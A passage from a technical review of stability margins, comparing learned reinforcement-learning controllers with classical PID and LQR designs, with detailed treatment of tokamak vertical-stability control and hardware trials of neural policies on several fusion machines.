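4. Repeat the differentiation at nearby states within the normal range of operation. Large changes in the slope reveal kinks, ripples or saturation.
5. Write down a pass criterion and a run length several times longer than the slowest motion of the plant and the memory of the policy. Raise and lower the gain until the loop fails, then add delay. Use several starting states and disturbance sizes.
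6. Inject small sine waves, calculate $L=-c/u$ as for a linear loop, and repeat with larger amplitudes.
7. Compare the results and investigate any disagreement. Report the smallest margin together with the operating point, signal size and pass criterion.

Delay tests need fine time steps. Shin and colleagues trained with a sampling time of 10 milliseconds, and one extra sample of delay adds 7 degrees of phase lag at 2 hertz. A binary search is reliable only if a loop that fails at one delay fails at every longer one. Some loops become stable again at longer delays, so a coarse scan should come first.

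### Limits on physical parameters

Engineers can also express a margin as the range of a mass or length over which the loop stays stable. *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) approximates a trained policy with a linear-quadratic polynomial and applies Lyapunov analysis to the result, which gives thresholds for the plant's physical parameters. Without further training, the policy then ran on the corresponding hardware over a wide range of states and parameters, and the experiments agreed with the analysis.

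An operator can use such thresholds to see which conditions to avoid, and testing them on hardware makes them more credible. But, as with the fitted plant models earlier, the Lyapunov argument applies to the network only if there is a bound on the fitting error. It also doesn't replace a gain or delay margin for errors that none of the listed parameters describe.

### Comparisons with PID and LQR

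A neural policy's margin is easier to judge when compared with a classical controller's on the same plant. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, compares PID, LQR and a network trained with DDPG on a slow first-order plant with a sticking valve. The simulations come from a 2024 conference paper. The network was trained without delay, and the tests added delays of 5 to 300 seconds. The network worked at delays below about 20 seconds and performed poorly at longer ones. The classical controllers also deteriorated, and their responses diverged at a delay of 300 seconds.

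These figures don't show that the network had a fifteenth of the delay margin, because poor tracking and divergence are different kinds of failure. Wafi also warns that the results depend on the chosen gains and settings. The plant has a time constant of 156 seconds. Ignoring the valve, a proportional controller with a loop gain of 13 would have a delay margin of 20 seconds, and one with a loop gain of 2 would have 189 seconds. A high gain alone could therefore explain a limit near 20 seconds. The network's reward favoured high gains because it depended only on tracking error and did not penalize control effort.

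*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compares four learning algorithms with LQI, an LQR with integral action, on a non-minimum-phase plant, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor. All the controllers shared one quadratic cost, and the ten metrics included gain margin and delay margin. Classical control remained competitive in accuracy and reliability under several conditions. But when the tests combined actuator saturation with unmodelled dynamics like those in Rohrs and colleagues' example, LQI became unstable while all four learned controllers stayed stable.

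This result is a counterexample to the idea that learned policies are always more fragile. It is weaker evidence about linear margins, because saturation changes the effective gain. Agyei and colleagues also used the same LQI weights for every plant to avoid favouring the classical controller, so an LQI tuned for saturation on that plant might not have failed.

### Smaller margins or unreported ones?

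Using a network doesn't by itself reduce the margins. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) describes a network that reproduces a textbook PID controller on eight classical plants. The network computes the same commands, so it has the same margins. Venkataraman and Seiler showed with their fragile linear policy that the training objective matters more. By contrast, training quickly increased a small initial margin in the scalar LQR simulations of *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*.

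The published values suggest that the margins of neural policies are hard to predict, but they don't establish that these margins tend to be smaller than those of classical controllers. An LQR with full state measurement has guaranteed margins for any valid choice of weights, while the margins of the quadrotor networks ranged from 22 to 140 milliseconds on one task. An engineer can't tell from a new network's reward or test error where in such a range its margin will fall.

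Studies also often omit stability margins. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned controller with LQR on a vibrating beam. Its stability criteria are energy decay, the size and smoothness of the command, and the decay time and accumulated energy relative to LQR. A loop could do well on all of these and still tolerate very little delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) finds that most learning methods designed for delay rely on empirical performance and lack formal stability guarantees.

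A fair test of whether neural policies have smaller margins than classical controllers would require training many networks on one plant and comparing their disk and delay margins with those of an LQR or H-infinity controller that has the same crossover frequency. Without that match, a classical controller could appear more robust to delay than a network simply because it is slower.

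## How classical tokamak controllers are designed and tested

Most tokamaks run on classical controllers, usually a set of PID loops that engineers design on a linear model and retune during experiments. The hardest task is holding the plasma's vertical position. If that loop fails, the plasma drifts into the wall, which ends the shot and can damage the machine through heat and electromagnetic forces. Besides its phase margin, engineers judge the loop by two measures specific to their field: how strongly the vessel restrains the plasma, and how far the plasma can move before the power supplies cannot bring it back.

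### Why the plasma runs away slowly

An elongated plasma has more volume and keeps its heat longer, so designers accept the vertical instability that comes with it. The coils that stretch the plasma also pull it further from the centre once it has moved up or down. If these forces acted alone, the plasma would be lost within microseconds, too fast for any power supply to react.

The metal vessel slows the plasma's motion enough for a controller to handle. When the plasma moves, it induces eddy currents in the vessel that push it back. These currents would hold the plasma in place if the vessel had no electrical resistance, but resistance makes them decay, so the plasma slowly drifts away.

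A vessel with a single current loop is enough to show what sets the growth rate. Let $z$ be the displacement, $I$ the eddy current, and $L$ and $R$ the loop's inductance and resistance. Moving the plasma by $z$ adds a flux $mz$ to the loop, and a current $I$ in the loop exerts a force $mI$ on the plasma. The shaping coils add a destabilizing force $kz$. The plasma is so light that these forces must almost balance at every instant, so

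$$L\frac{dI}{dt} + RI + m\frac{dz}{dt} = 0, \qquad kz + mI = 0.$$

Eliminating $z$ gives the growth rate

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{m_s\,\tau_w}, \qquad \tau_w = \frac{L}{R}, \qquad m_s = \frac{m^2}{kL} - 1.$$

The wall time $\tau_w$ is how long eddy currents last. A vessel without resistance would push back with a force of $m^2/L$ per unit of displacement, and the passive stability margin $m_s$ is the fraction by which this force exceeds the destabilizing force. If $m_s$ falls to zero, even a vessel without resistance can't hold the plasma.

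Humphreys, Casper and colleagues, in *Experimental vertical stability studies for ITER performance and design guidance*, define the same margin for real machines, with matrices in place of $L$ and $m$. Engineers operated at margins as low as about 0.10 on TCV, 0.16 on DIII-D and 0.26 on Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT. The TCV controller could therefore control a plasma whose growth time was only a tenth of the wall time. Coils, vessels and power supplies differ, so a margin of 0.2 can be comfortable on one machine and uncontrollable on another. To compare machines, Humphreys and colleagues divide the margin by the lowest value that each machine can control.

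SPARC, a high-field tokamak designed by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has an unusually thick wall. In *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024) calculate a growth rate of 91 per second and a wall time of 45 milliseconds, which implies a passive margin of about 0.24. Wai and colleagues' NSTX-U example has a growth time of 12 milliseconds and a vessel time of 25 milliseconds, which implies a margin of about 0.5. The two margins are only roughly comparable because the studies define wall time differently.

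Adding metal near the plasma doesn't always make control easier. In the SPARC model, steel plates inside the vessel lowered the growth rate from 91 to 73 per second, but the control coils then also had to work against eddy currents in the plates, and the plasma returned slightly more slowly after a disturbance. The final design does not include the plates.

### Rigid and non-rigid plasma models

For a real machine, engineers divide the vessel into rings and treat every coil, every ring and the plasma as a circuit. If $I$ now lists all the currents and $V$ the applied voltages, the circuits obey

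$$V = RI + (M + X)\frac{dI}{dt}.$$

The matrix $M$ contains the mutual inductances, and $X$ accounts for the flux the plasma adds to each conductor as it responds to changing currents. The state matrix is $A = -(M+X)^{-1}R$, and its one unstable eigenvalue is the vertical growth rate. The matrices $M$ and $R$ follow from the machine's geometry and materials, so most of the uncertainty about the plasma is in $X$.

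A rigid model lets the plasma shift up, down, inwards or outwards, but keeps its current distribution fixed. It is quick enough to calculate in real time. A non-rigid model also lets the current redistribute so that the plasma still satisfies the Grad-Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic forces. One way to build such a model is to change the current in each conductor slightly, solve for the new equilibrium and record the difference.

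The choice between rigid and non-rigid plasma models matters most for the growth rate of the vertical instability, which vertical control depends on. Rigid models tend to underpredict this rate. Kumar and colleagues explain that at high elongation it is sensitive to the plasma's pressure profile, its internal current distribution and its distance from the wall. They therefore used a non-rigid model in their study of ARC, a planned fusion power plant.

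Both kinds of model are linear. Nelson and colleagues found that their linear SPARC calculations agreed with nonlinear ones to within 10 per cent for a few representative equilibria. This supports the linearization, but an error in the description of the machine could affect both calculations. For example, a two-dimensional model misses currents that flow through brackets and supports. In a three-dimensional SPARC model, the first design of the coil supports cut the control field by almost half during the first 5 milliseconds, so engineers added insulating layers to block the currents.

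### The maximum controllable displacement

The passive margin doesn't depend on the power supplies, but their limits determine how large a disturbance the control loop can correct. Humphreys and colleagues quantify this with the maximum controllable displacement, $\Delta Z_{max}$. In their thought experiment, the plasma drifts while the controller is off, and then the power supplies receive the largest possible command to push it back. $\Delta Z_{max}$ is the greatest drift from which the plasma still returns.

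The toy plasma had a limit of $v_{max}/\gamma$ with an actuator that responds instantly. Humphreys and colleagues model a real supply as a pure delay $T_d$ followed by a steady rise in coil current over a time $T_c$. With this supply, the toy plasma's limit becomes

$$\Delta Z_{max} = \frac{v_{max}}{\gamma}\; e^{-\gamma T_d}\; \frac{1-e^{-\gamma T_c}}{\gamma T_c}.$$

Increasing the growth rate from 100 to 400 per second reduces the displacement by a factor of 4 with an instant actuator, and by a factor of 12 with an actuator that has a delay of 0.5 milliseconds and a rise time of 10 milliseconds. In a tokamak, the vessel also shields the coils, which reduces the displacement further.

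The new measures complement the phase margin because they depend on different parts of the loop.

| Measure | Controller gains | Delay | Power-supply limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stability margin | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Maximum controllable displacement | no effect under full command | reduces it | set it |
| Phase margin | strong effect | reduces it | no effect |

Engineers usually state $\Delta Z_{max}$ as a fraction of the minor radius, which is half the width of the plasma. Nelson and colleagues take their thresholds from the multi-machine study: about 2 per cent means control will be lost, 4 per cent is marginal, more than 5 per cent is safe and more than 10 per cent is robust. *ITER Vertical Stability Guidance from Multi-machine Experiments* likewise concludes that operating machines need more than 4 per cent.

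ITER's original design, which used only coils outside the vessel for fast vertical control, failed this test. Humphreys and colleagues calculated a maximum displacement of about 4 centimetres, or 2 per cent of the minor radius, for a plasma at the end of the current ramp-up. SPARC's maximum is about 3.5 centimetres, but this is 6 per cent of its minor radius because its plasma is much smaller.

In *Plasma vertical stabilization in ITER-FEAT* (2001), Beghi, Cavinato and colleagues traced a limited phase margin in an earlier version of ITER to the position of its coils. After a design review in 2007 and 2008, ITER gained a set of coils inside the vessel. According to *ITER Vertical Stability and Shape Control Studies*, models predict that these coils make ITER's control about as robust as that of operating tokamaks.

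The thresholds are meaningful only relative to the disturbances a plasma experiences. Nelson and colleagues report that noise typically causes position errors of 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the minor radius on several machines. Edge-localized modes, which are bursts that expel heat and current from the plasma's edge, have moved plasmas by about 3 per cent on DIII-D and by up to 5 to 10 per cent on JET. A machine that just meets the 5 per cent threshold could therefore still lose control of its plasma if its disturbances were as large as the largest on JET. Nelson and colleagues expect most disturbances on SPARC to stay within 3 per cent and some to reach 5 per cent.

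The derivative term of a PID controller amplifies noise, so noise can also limit control without moving the plasma. *Plasma vertical stabilisation in ITER* (Gribov, Kavin and colleagues) therefore studies both the largest free drift that the system can stop and the most noise it tolerates in the measurement of vertical velocity. The usual displacement calculation assumes that the plasma has no mass and stays in force balance while it is displaced. *Non-equilibrium perturbations of the vertically unstable mode in tokamaks* (Isernia, 2024) examines disturbances for which this assumption doesn't hold.

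### Designing the vertical loop on NSTX-U

Engineers normally design the fast vertical loop first, because the slower loops need a stable plasma to act on. Wai and colleagues carry out the whole procedure for NSTX-U, using a plasma with an elongation of 1.9 and a growth rate of 84 per second.

Designers first check whether control is feasible. A kilovolt on the control coils takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to produce enough field inside the vessel to shift the plasma by a centimetre. Since the instability takes 12 milliseconds to grow by a factor of $e$, the coils are fast enough.

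The controller has a proportional and a derivative term and drives two coils, one above the plasma and one below, in opposite directions. Wai and colleagues estimate the gains by comparing the field needed per metre of displacement with the field that each volt produces within one growth time. These gains, 8,700 volts per metre and 104 volts per metre per second, stabilize the model before any tuning, but the phase margin is only 21 degrees and the overshoot is about 80 per cent. Tuning raises the phase margin to 34 degrees and reduces the overshoot to 50 per cent.

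Using two more coil pairs can further increase the phase margin. These pairs affect the plasma almost as quickly as the main pair, and using them lightly makes the field more uniform. In a comparison on a representative equilibrium, adding them at 20 to 30 per cent of the main pair's strength increased the phase margin from 32 to 38 degrees. The coils and power supplies already exist, so this requires little more than a software change.

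Wai and colleagues call a loop marginal if its phase margin is below 30 degrees and robust if it is above 60, so even the improved design is well below the robust range. It would also miss the 45 degrees that the aerospace standard requires. The margin calculations assume a delay of only 0.1 milliseconds. With a delay of about 1 millisecond, the loop would almost certainly be unstable in practice.

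The maximum controllable displacement gives a very different assessment of the same plasma, so an engineer who calculated only one of the two measures would misjudge the loop. The displacement approaches 30 centimetres because NSTX-U's power supplies are strong, which is robust by the usual thresholds. Wai and colleagues consider the measure too optimistic because it doesn't reflect the loop's sensitivity to model errors or poor tuning. It also comes from a linear model, and Nelson and colleagues warn that nonlinear effects can make the achievable displacement much smaller, especially over large distances.

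### Inverting a response map to control the shape

Once the vertical position is stable, engineers add loops to control the plasma current, radial position and shape. Shape control is difficult because every coil affects many parts of the boundary. NSTX-U has eight independent sets of coils, and the design by Wai and colleagues controls 20 points on the boundary and the magnetic field at two other points.

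The common solution is to invert a response map. A matrix $T$ states how the shape changes when the coil currents change by $\delta I$. For a measured shape error $e$, the controller chooses the $\delta I$ that minimizes

$$\|W_y(T\,\delta I - e)\|^2 + \|W_I\,\delta I\|^2.$$

Designers use the weights $W_y$ to prioritize the more important parts of the shape and $W_I$ to discourage the use of particular coils. PID gains then set how quickly the controller corrects each error. When there are many control points, designers group errors that tend to occur together and control a few of these patterns, as in the eXtreme Shape Controller on JET. If coil currents are close to their limits, a small optimization can solve the same problem with those limits as constraints.

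LQG, H-infinity synthesis and MPC can design a controller for all the coils at once, but Wai and colleagues prefer inversion because it is simple, already used on many tokamaks and easy for operators to adjust. They also recommend measuring shape errors as differences in magnetic flux rather than in centimetres. Flux responds linearly to the coil currents, so the linear map stays accurate over a larger range.

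A better plasma model doesn't always produce a better map. Wai and colleagues compared simple maps with a full dynamic simulation for one NSTX-U coil. The steady-state map from a non-rigid plasma model had the wrong sign for some parts of the boundary, while a map that ignored the plasma's response matched the simulation much better. Wai and colleagues suspect this is because eddy currents in the vessel damp the plasma's motion, and they note that the result may not apply to other tokamaks.

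### When the shape loop disturbs the vertical loop

A controller that relies on the settled response can push the plasma the wrong way, because an unstable plasma initially moves in the opposite direction. Stronger current in an upper coil pulls the plasma up, but the point where the forces balance moves down. The toy plasma $dy/dt = \gamma(y+u)$ behaves the same way. Under the controller $u = -2(y - 0.5)$, the position $y$ moves from 0 to 1 while the command $u$ goes from $+1$ to $-1$. Similarly, someone balancing a stick on one hand has to move the hand left at first to carry the stick to the right.

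A shape controller that relies on the plasma's steady-state response first pushes the plasma the wrong way, against the vertical control loop. This initial reversal appears as a zero with a positive real part in the transfer function from shaping voltages to coil currents, like the zero that limited Doyle's LQG controllers. Wai and colleagues recommend not using shape control in the vertical direction, or at least making it clearly slower there than the zero.

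NSTX-U had no such separation, and in many of its shots the plasma oscillated vertically. When Wai and colleagues ran the original controller in a nonlinear simulator, the plasma oscillated similarly, by 3.5 centimetres in each direction, but at a different frequency from the experiment. They then made the shape controller's penalty on opposite currents in the upper and lower coils ten times larger, which eliminated the oscillations in a simulated change of elongation. They have shown this improvement and the extra phase margin only in simulation.

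The loops for radial position and plasma current can also interfere with each other. In the NSTX-U model, each responded well when the other was off, but with both on, the plasma oscillated widely. As with the spinning satellite, testing one loop at a time would have missed the problem, so Wai and colleagues advise tuning the two together.

Saturation also couples the loops. If one coil reaches its voltage limit, the other coils may still compensate for a change in that coil's current that never happens. A controller can reduce this effect by scaling down the current errors of the saturated coils before calculating the voltages.

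### Robust and optimal designs on EAST and TCV

On EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei, PID controllers routinely control the plasma's shape. Liu and colleagues report that these controllers work well for most plasmas but poorly for complicated shapes, because each loop uses only some of the coils. Their H-infinity controller uses all 12 power supplies to control nine quantities. Its synthesis method came from earlier work on TCV, and engineers had also studied multivariable magnetic control on JET, DIII-D and NSTX.

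In simulation, the H-infinity controller coordinated EAST's coils and kept the shape errors largely independent of each other, even when some power supplies reached their voltage limits. But Liu and colleagues simulated the plasma with the same rigid model they had used to design the controller, so these runs did not test it against errors in the plasma response. They conclude that the stability margins are good but give no values for them, so it remains largely unclear how much model error the controller would tolerate.

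Cruz, Moret and colleagues (2014) tested a vertical controller on the TCV tokamak in *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization*. They reduced a rigid plasma model from 52 states to two and found that the fastest way to return the plasma to its target is to apply full power in one direction and then in the other, switching at a calculated moment. Full power made the simulated plasma oscillate, so the final version applies less force when the plasma is moving slowly.

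Cruz and colleagues then ran the new controller and the standard PID controller in two shots with the same settings. Each shot increased the elongation steadily from 0.5 seconds onwards, which made the plasma harder to control. The PID controller lost control at about 0.65 seconds and the new controller at about 0.8, so the new controller withstood about twice the increase in elongation. This is an improvement on real hardware, but with only one shot for each controller, some of the difference may be chance. The new controller is optimal for its nominal model, but its design doesn't include an uncertainty set.

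### Checks before and during commissioning

A classical tokamak controller usually enters service without a formal certificate. Engineers instead build confidence through a series of checks.

**Comparison with measurements.** *Maximum Controllable Displacement* describes experiments on NSTX, the predecessor of NSTX-U, in which researchers switched off the vertical control, let the plasma drift a given distance and switched the control back on. This directly measures the maximum controllable displacement, $\Delta Z_{max}$. Engineers can also fit an exponential to the free drift and compare its growth rate with the model's.

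A single linear model covers only one plasma shape and current profile, so Nelson and colleagues tested a controller on a family of simulated SPARC plasmas, each displaced by 5 per cent of the minor radius. They counted a plasma as recovered only if it returned without coming within a centimetre of the wall. The controller recovered every plasma with a coil-current limit of 20 kiloamperes, but with a limit of 15 it lost several of those with the highest growth rates. They also varied the supply voltage and the delay, testing about 40 plasmas for each combination. With a filter time of 0.2 milliseconds, 300 volts was enough to recover them all, but with 1 millisecond the coils needed about 450 volts.

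Wai and colleagues tested their controller in nonlinear simulations of whole shots, including an emergency shutdown and a plasma with an elongation of 2.3, the highest that NSTX-U has reached. The controller held that plasma but lost control at higher elongations. This agrees with the machine's known limit, which makes the simulator's other results more credible. However, the simulator did not match the frequency of the vertical oscillation, which is a reason to be cautious about margins calculated with it.

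During commissioning, operators can start with feedback on only the vertical position, radial position and plasma current, while the remaining coils follow a planned program. They add shape feedback once these loops work. Later experiments test the controller's limits. *XP811 Vertical stability*, a run plan from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, calls for raising the elongation from 1.8 in steps of 0.1 to find the highest value the controller can handle.

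### Loss of control and what the margins predicted

Vertical position gives poor warning that control of the plasma is about to be lost. A controller can hold the plasma exactly on target while a change in the plasma's internal current or its distance from the wall raises the growth rate of the vertical instability. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose estimating the growth rate during the shot and controlling it directly. EAST already had real-time estimates from a rigid model, but these were only advisory.

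Kumar and colleagues tested their controller in 24 simulations of ARC, whose coils would all be outside the vessel. The controller succeeded fully in 12 cases and marginally in eight, and lost the plasma in four. The losses occurred at the highest growth rates and when actuators reached their limits, which is consistent with the formula for $\Delta Z_{max}$. The cases deliberately included degraded actuators and sudden disturbances, so the 17 per cent loss rate is not a forecast of how often ARC would lose control.

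Experiments can locate the limit more directly. In *Vertical stability margin studies on TCV*, Villone, Ambrosino and colleagues slowly increased the elongation while edge-localized modes repeatedly disturbed the plasma. The passive margin at the moment the controller failed was the smallest it could handle. They calculated this margin with a plasma model because no instrument measures it. The limit also depends on the controller and the disturbance, so a different controller could fail earlier or later on the same plasma.

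On NSTX-U, the margins roughly agree with the operating record. A phase margin of 32 to 34 degrees suggests a loop that works but tolerates little extra phase lag, and the plasma did oscillate in many shots. The much larger $\Delta Z_{max}$ did not indicate this problem.

Like the aircraft accidents, these experiments don't give a failure rate for ordinary operation, because operators use the ramps to push the plasma until control fails. ITER's designers need that rate because stress and fatigue limits on the machine's inner wall allow only a small number of the worst losses of vertical control. Humphreys and colleagues suggest finding the conditions in which existing tokamaks lose control as rarely as ITER must, and giving ITER the same margins relative to its size. This assumes that disturbances also grow in proportion to the plasma's size.

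## Hardware trials of learned tokamak controllers

Neural policies have controlled plasmas on at least four tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, and the Chinese machines HL-3 and EXL-50U. Their developers tested them in simulation first and then in short trials, much as engineers do with classical controllers. The trials vary widely in how much of the control task the network handled, and only some tested whether it could hold an unstable plasma by itself.

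### TCV and DIII-D

Degrave and colleagues ran the first of these policies on TCV. They trained it in a simulator that solves for the plasma's equilibrium and current, then used it on the machine without further training. Each target shape needed its own policy. The network controlled the plasma's vertical position as well as its current and shape, whereas the model-predictive controller later tested on TCV left the vertical position to an existing loop. In 2024, Tracey and colleagues published *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, which aimed for better accuracy and shorter training and included new TCV experiments. These discharges are strong evidence that one network can replace several control loops, but weaker evidence about robustness, because neither study set out to measure how much extra delay or gain error the controllers would tolerate.

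DIII-D's usual shape controller reconstructs the plasma boundary from magnetic measurements and corrects it with PID loops, 4,000 times per second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026) replaced both steps with a network that maps the raw measurements to commands for 18 coils. Before the trials, their evidence came from training the network on randomized simulations. In the first version, each run started with temperatures, impurity levels and coil currents drawn from set ranges, and the simulator added noise to the sensor readings.

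Subbotin and colleagues argue that these ranges clearly define where the policy should be robust, and that a power plant could treat anything outside them as a failure and activate its protection systems. The ranges resemble an uncertainty set, but they come without a proof and don't include extra delay or errors in actuator gain. Training also discounted future rewards so strongly that the effective horizon was only about 10 milliseconds, so slow instabilities were hardly penalized.

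In the first test on DIII-D, the policy had control for half a second while the machine's separate 20 kHz vertical loop kept running. In the next discharge it had control for 3 seconds, and the team switched the vertical loop off partway through. Control quality stayed the same until the discharge ended. This is good direct evidence of stability, because the network had to hold the plasma without the vertical loop, but it comes from one discharge. The outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall than intended. The heating was stronger than in the reference plasma, and the policy produced 15 per cent less total coil current.

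A policy trained on a weakly heated plasma also controlled a strongly heated one, with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. Later policies, trained on a range of fixed pressure profiles, handled changes in heating better. Their mean boundary error over the last 100 milliseconds of each of 11 runs was mostly below 1.2 centimetres, which excludes the transients after takeover. Subbotin and colleagues give no stability margin or certificate.

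In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a DIII-D policy to follow moving targets and tolerate failed sensors. Each magnetic sensor had a 30 per cent chance of being absent throughout a training run. In simulations with 33 of 114 sensors switched off, the policy's mean shape error was 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on exactly that set of failures. Policies trained with 50 or 70 per cent of the sensors missing performed worse and sometimes lost the intended type of plasma boundary.

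Two discharges on DIII-D then revealed an error that simulation had missed in the position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. For one target, the X-point was off by 1.0 centimetre in the training simulator, 2.8 centimetres in an independent simulator and 6.9 centimetres on the machine. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that a systematic offset in the real sensor readings may be responsible. The plasma stayed in the intended configuration in both discharges. In the independent simulator, DIII-D's conventional controller had a smaller shape error than the policy on all three targets tested.

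### Learned plasma models on HL-3 and MAST Upgrade

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, trained a policy on a neural network's predictions instead of a physics simulator. The network had learned to predict the plasma's behaviour from 832 earlier discharges under PID control. On HL-3, the policy commanded 17 coils for 400 milliseconds in one discharge. In another, it controlled the plasma for 100 milliseconds and reached a target shape that was not in its training.

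The model was trained on 832 discharges, all successful, so it had few examples of a plasma going out of control. It is therefore least reliable in the situations that matter most for a stability test. Wu and colleagues also limited changes in each coil's voltage command to 20 volts per millisecond to protect the hardware. As on the Gripen, such a rate limit can add lag that a small-signal margin does not include.

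Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, tested another HL-3 policy only in simulation. Its training partly rewards it for behaving like the PID controller, which should keep it away from commands whose effects the simulator predicts badly. As an example of the danger, they cite an experiment on the Korean tokamak KSTAR, in which a policy trained on a learned model that could not predict fast instabilities drove the real plasma into a large tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the nested magnetic surfaces.

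A learned model can also work inside a classical controller, as Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) showed in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*. On MAST Upgrade, a spherical tokamak in England, neural networks predict how the plasma's shape responds to each coil current. The existing controller receives this response map about every 5 milliseconds and inverts it, whereas it previously used maps prepared in advance. The controller's gains and the machine's protection limits are unchanged. Before the first active trial, the team ran the new system during real discharges with its output disconnected from the coils and recorded what it would have requested.

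Four active discharges followed. Two ran for their planned duration, although in one the plasma visibly departed from the requested shape. A protection system ended the third at 563 milliseconds, which Amorisco and colleagues do not attribute to the new maps. In the fourth, the controller lost control of the shape after about 230 milliseconds, which the simulation run beforehand had not predicted. At any moment the shape controller is still a known linear map with fixed gains, so engineers can calculate its margins by classical methods, but they would have to repeat the calculation as the map changes.

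### Plasma current and position on EXL-50U

The Chinese company ENN operates EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to control the tokamak's plasma current and position 1,000 times per second. The network was too slow for the fast vertical coils, which stayed under PID control, so the trial doesn't test whether a network can stabilize the plasma's vertical motion.

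A simulation of the loop before the trial included measurement noise and a feedback delay of 2 milliseconds. The simulated plasma stayed within safe limits, with moderate vertical oscillations. This result covers only one delay, so it does not establish the delay margin.

More than ten discharges followed, and the policy controlled one of them for 650 milliseconds. The mean radial error was 5 millimetres, compared with 16 in a similar discharge under PID control, but the plasma current fluctuated more. The paper's text reports a 41 per cent reduction in mean squared radial error, but the values in its table imply 83 per cent, which is more consistent with the means and standard deviations reported beside the table.

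The policy had trained on limiter plasmas, whose edge touches a solid surface, and in the trials it could not fully sustain divertor plasmas, whose edge is set by the magnetic field. Guo and colleagues state that the policy has no hard safety guarantees and needs a backup PID controller and interlocks. They also warn that how it distributes current among the coils may reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance plasmas. The reward used in training contained no term for that margin.

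### Vertical control on EXL-50U

Vertical control is a harder test. In one series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77 per cent of those disruptions. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a policy to drive the fast vertical coils (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*).

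At each step the policy reads the vertical position $Z_t$, measured from the target, and chooses a voltage between $-180$ and 180 volts. Its reward is the fall in position error since the last step:

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|.$$

If these rewards are simply added up, all the intermediate errors cancel, and the total is the first error minus the last. A run that starts 1 centimetre off and ends on target earns 1 centimetre, whatever the plasma did in between. Discounting gives the intermediate errors some weight. With a discount factor $\beta$, the total over $T$ steps is

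$$|Z_0| - (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\beta^{t-1}|Z_t| - \beta^{T-1}|Z_T|.$$

Because the weights on the later errors add up to 1 and a training run stops when the error reaches 5 centimetres, losing the plasma lowers the reward by at most about as much as holding it steadily 5 centimetres off target. Runs also stop after 500 steps, or 50 milliseconds at the control rate of 10 kHz, and a 1-millimetre deviation that grows at a rate of 10 per second reaches only 1.6 millimetres by then. The reward therefore favours quick recovery but barely penalizes a slow instability, and it doesn't measure how close the loop is to losing control.

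The policy trained for 100,000 steps, or about 10 seconds of simulated plasma, on a model of a single discharge. Xing and colleagues checked their simulator by running the machine's PID controller in it. To reproduce two real discharges, they had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for the first and 2.3 for the second, and add noise. Without these changes, the simulated loop for the second discharge tended to lose control, although the real one had stayed bounded. Multiplying the measurement also multiplies the loop gain, so these corrections raised the gain by 7 to 8 dB, which is more than the 6 dB gain margin that the aerospace standard requires.

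Controllers designed on one discharge were then tested, without retuning, on a model of another. The target position rose to 5 centimetres, stayed there and returned to zero within 250 milliseconds. All controllers were tested with the same noise and a measurement delay of 1 millisecond. The average error in the table is calculated from the published error integral, which gives later errors more weight.

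| Controller | Settling time | Weighted average error | Typical (rms) voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 2.1 mm | 36 V |
| LQR | never settled | 31 mm | 38 V |
| LQR with integral action | 79 ms | 2.9 mm | 37 V |
| Policy | 10 ms | 4.5 mm | 24 V |
| Policy with integral action | 19 ms | 1.0 mm | 30 V |

The plain LQR controller kept the plasma under control but held it at the wrong height. Holding an unstable plasma away from its natural balance point requires a steady command, and without integral action this command can come only from a lasting error. Integral action removes this offset, and here it reduced LQR's average error by a factor of ten and the policy's by a factor of more than four. It also adds phase lag, which can reduce the phase margin, but Xing and colleagues don't report by how much.

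The policy's settling time of 10 milliseconds is the shortest that Xing and colleagues could have recorded. They count a loop as settled once its error has stayed within 5 millimetres for 20 milliseconds, and they begin checking at 10 milliseconds. Over the whole test, however, the policy's weighted error was twice that of PID.

On the machine, the policy took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable within each planned window. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compare the last 100 milliseconds of PID control with the first 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both controllers typically had mean errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. The comparison is useful because both controllers worked on the same plasma, although the policy always ran second, after PID had already brought the plasma under control.

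In one discharge, the policy was in control for 200 milliseconds and held the position well during the first half. In the second half, the plasma current ramped down, the position drifted and the oscillation grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the changing plasma and the model used in training. Engineers would also expect a growing oscillation under a fixed policy if the loop were losing its stability margin. The seven-discharge averages leave this period out because they stop 100 milliseconds after takeover. In a separate discharge, LQR held the plasma for 600 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres.

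### The missing margin calculation

Xing and colleagues report no gain, phase or delay margin for PID, LQR or the policy. They leave robust design and a careful treatment of delay, saturation and growth rate to future work.

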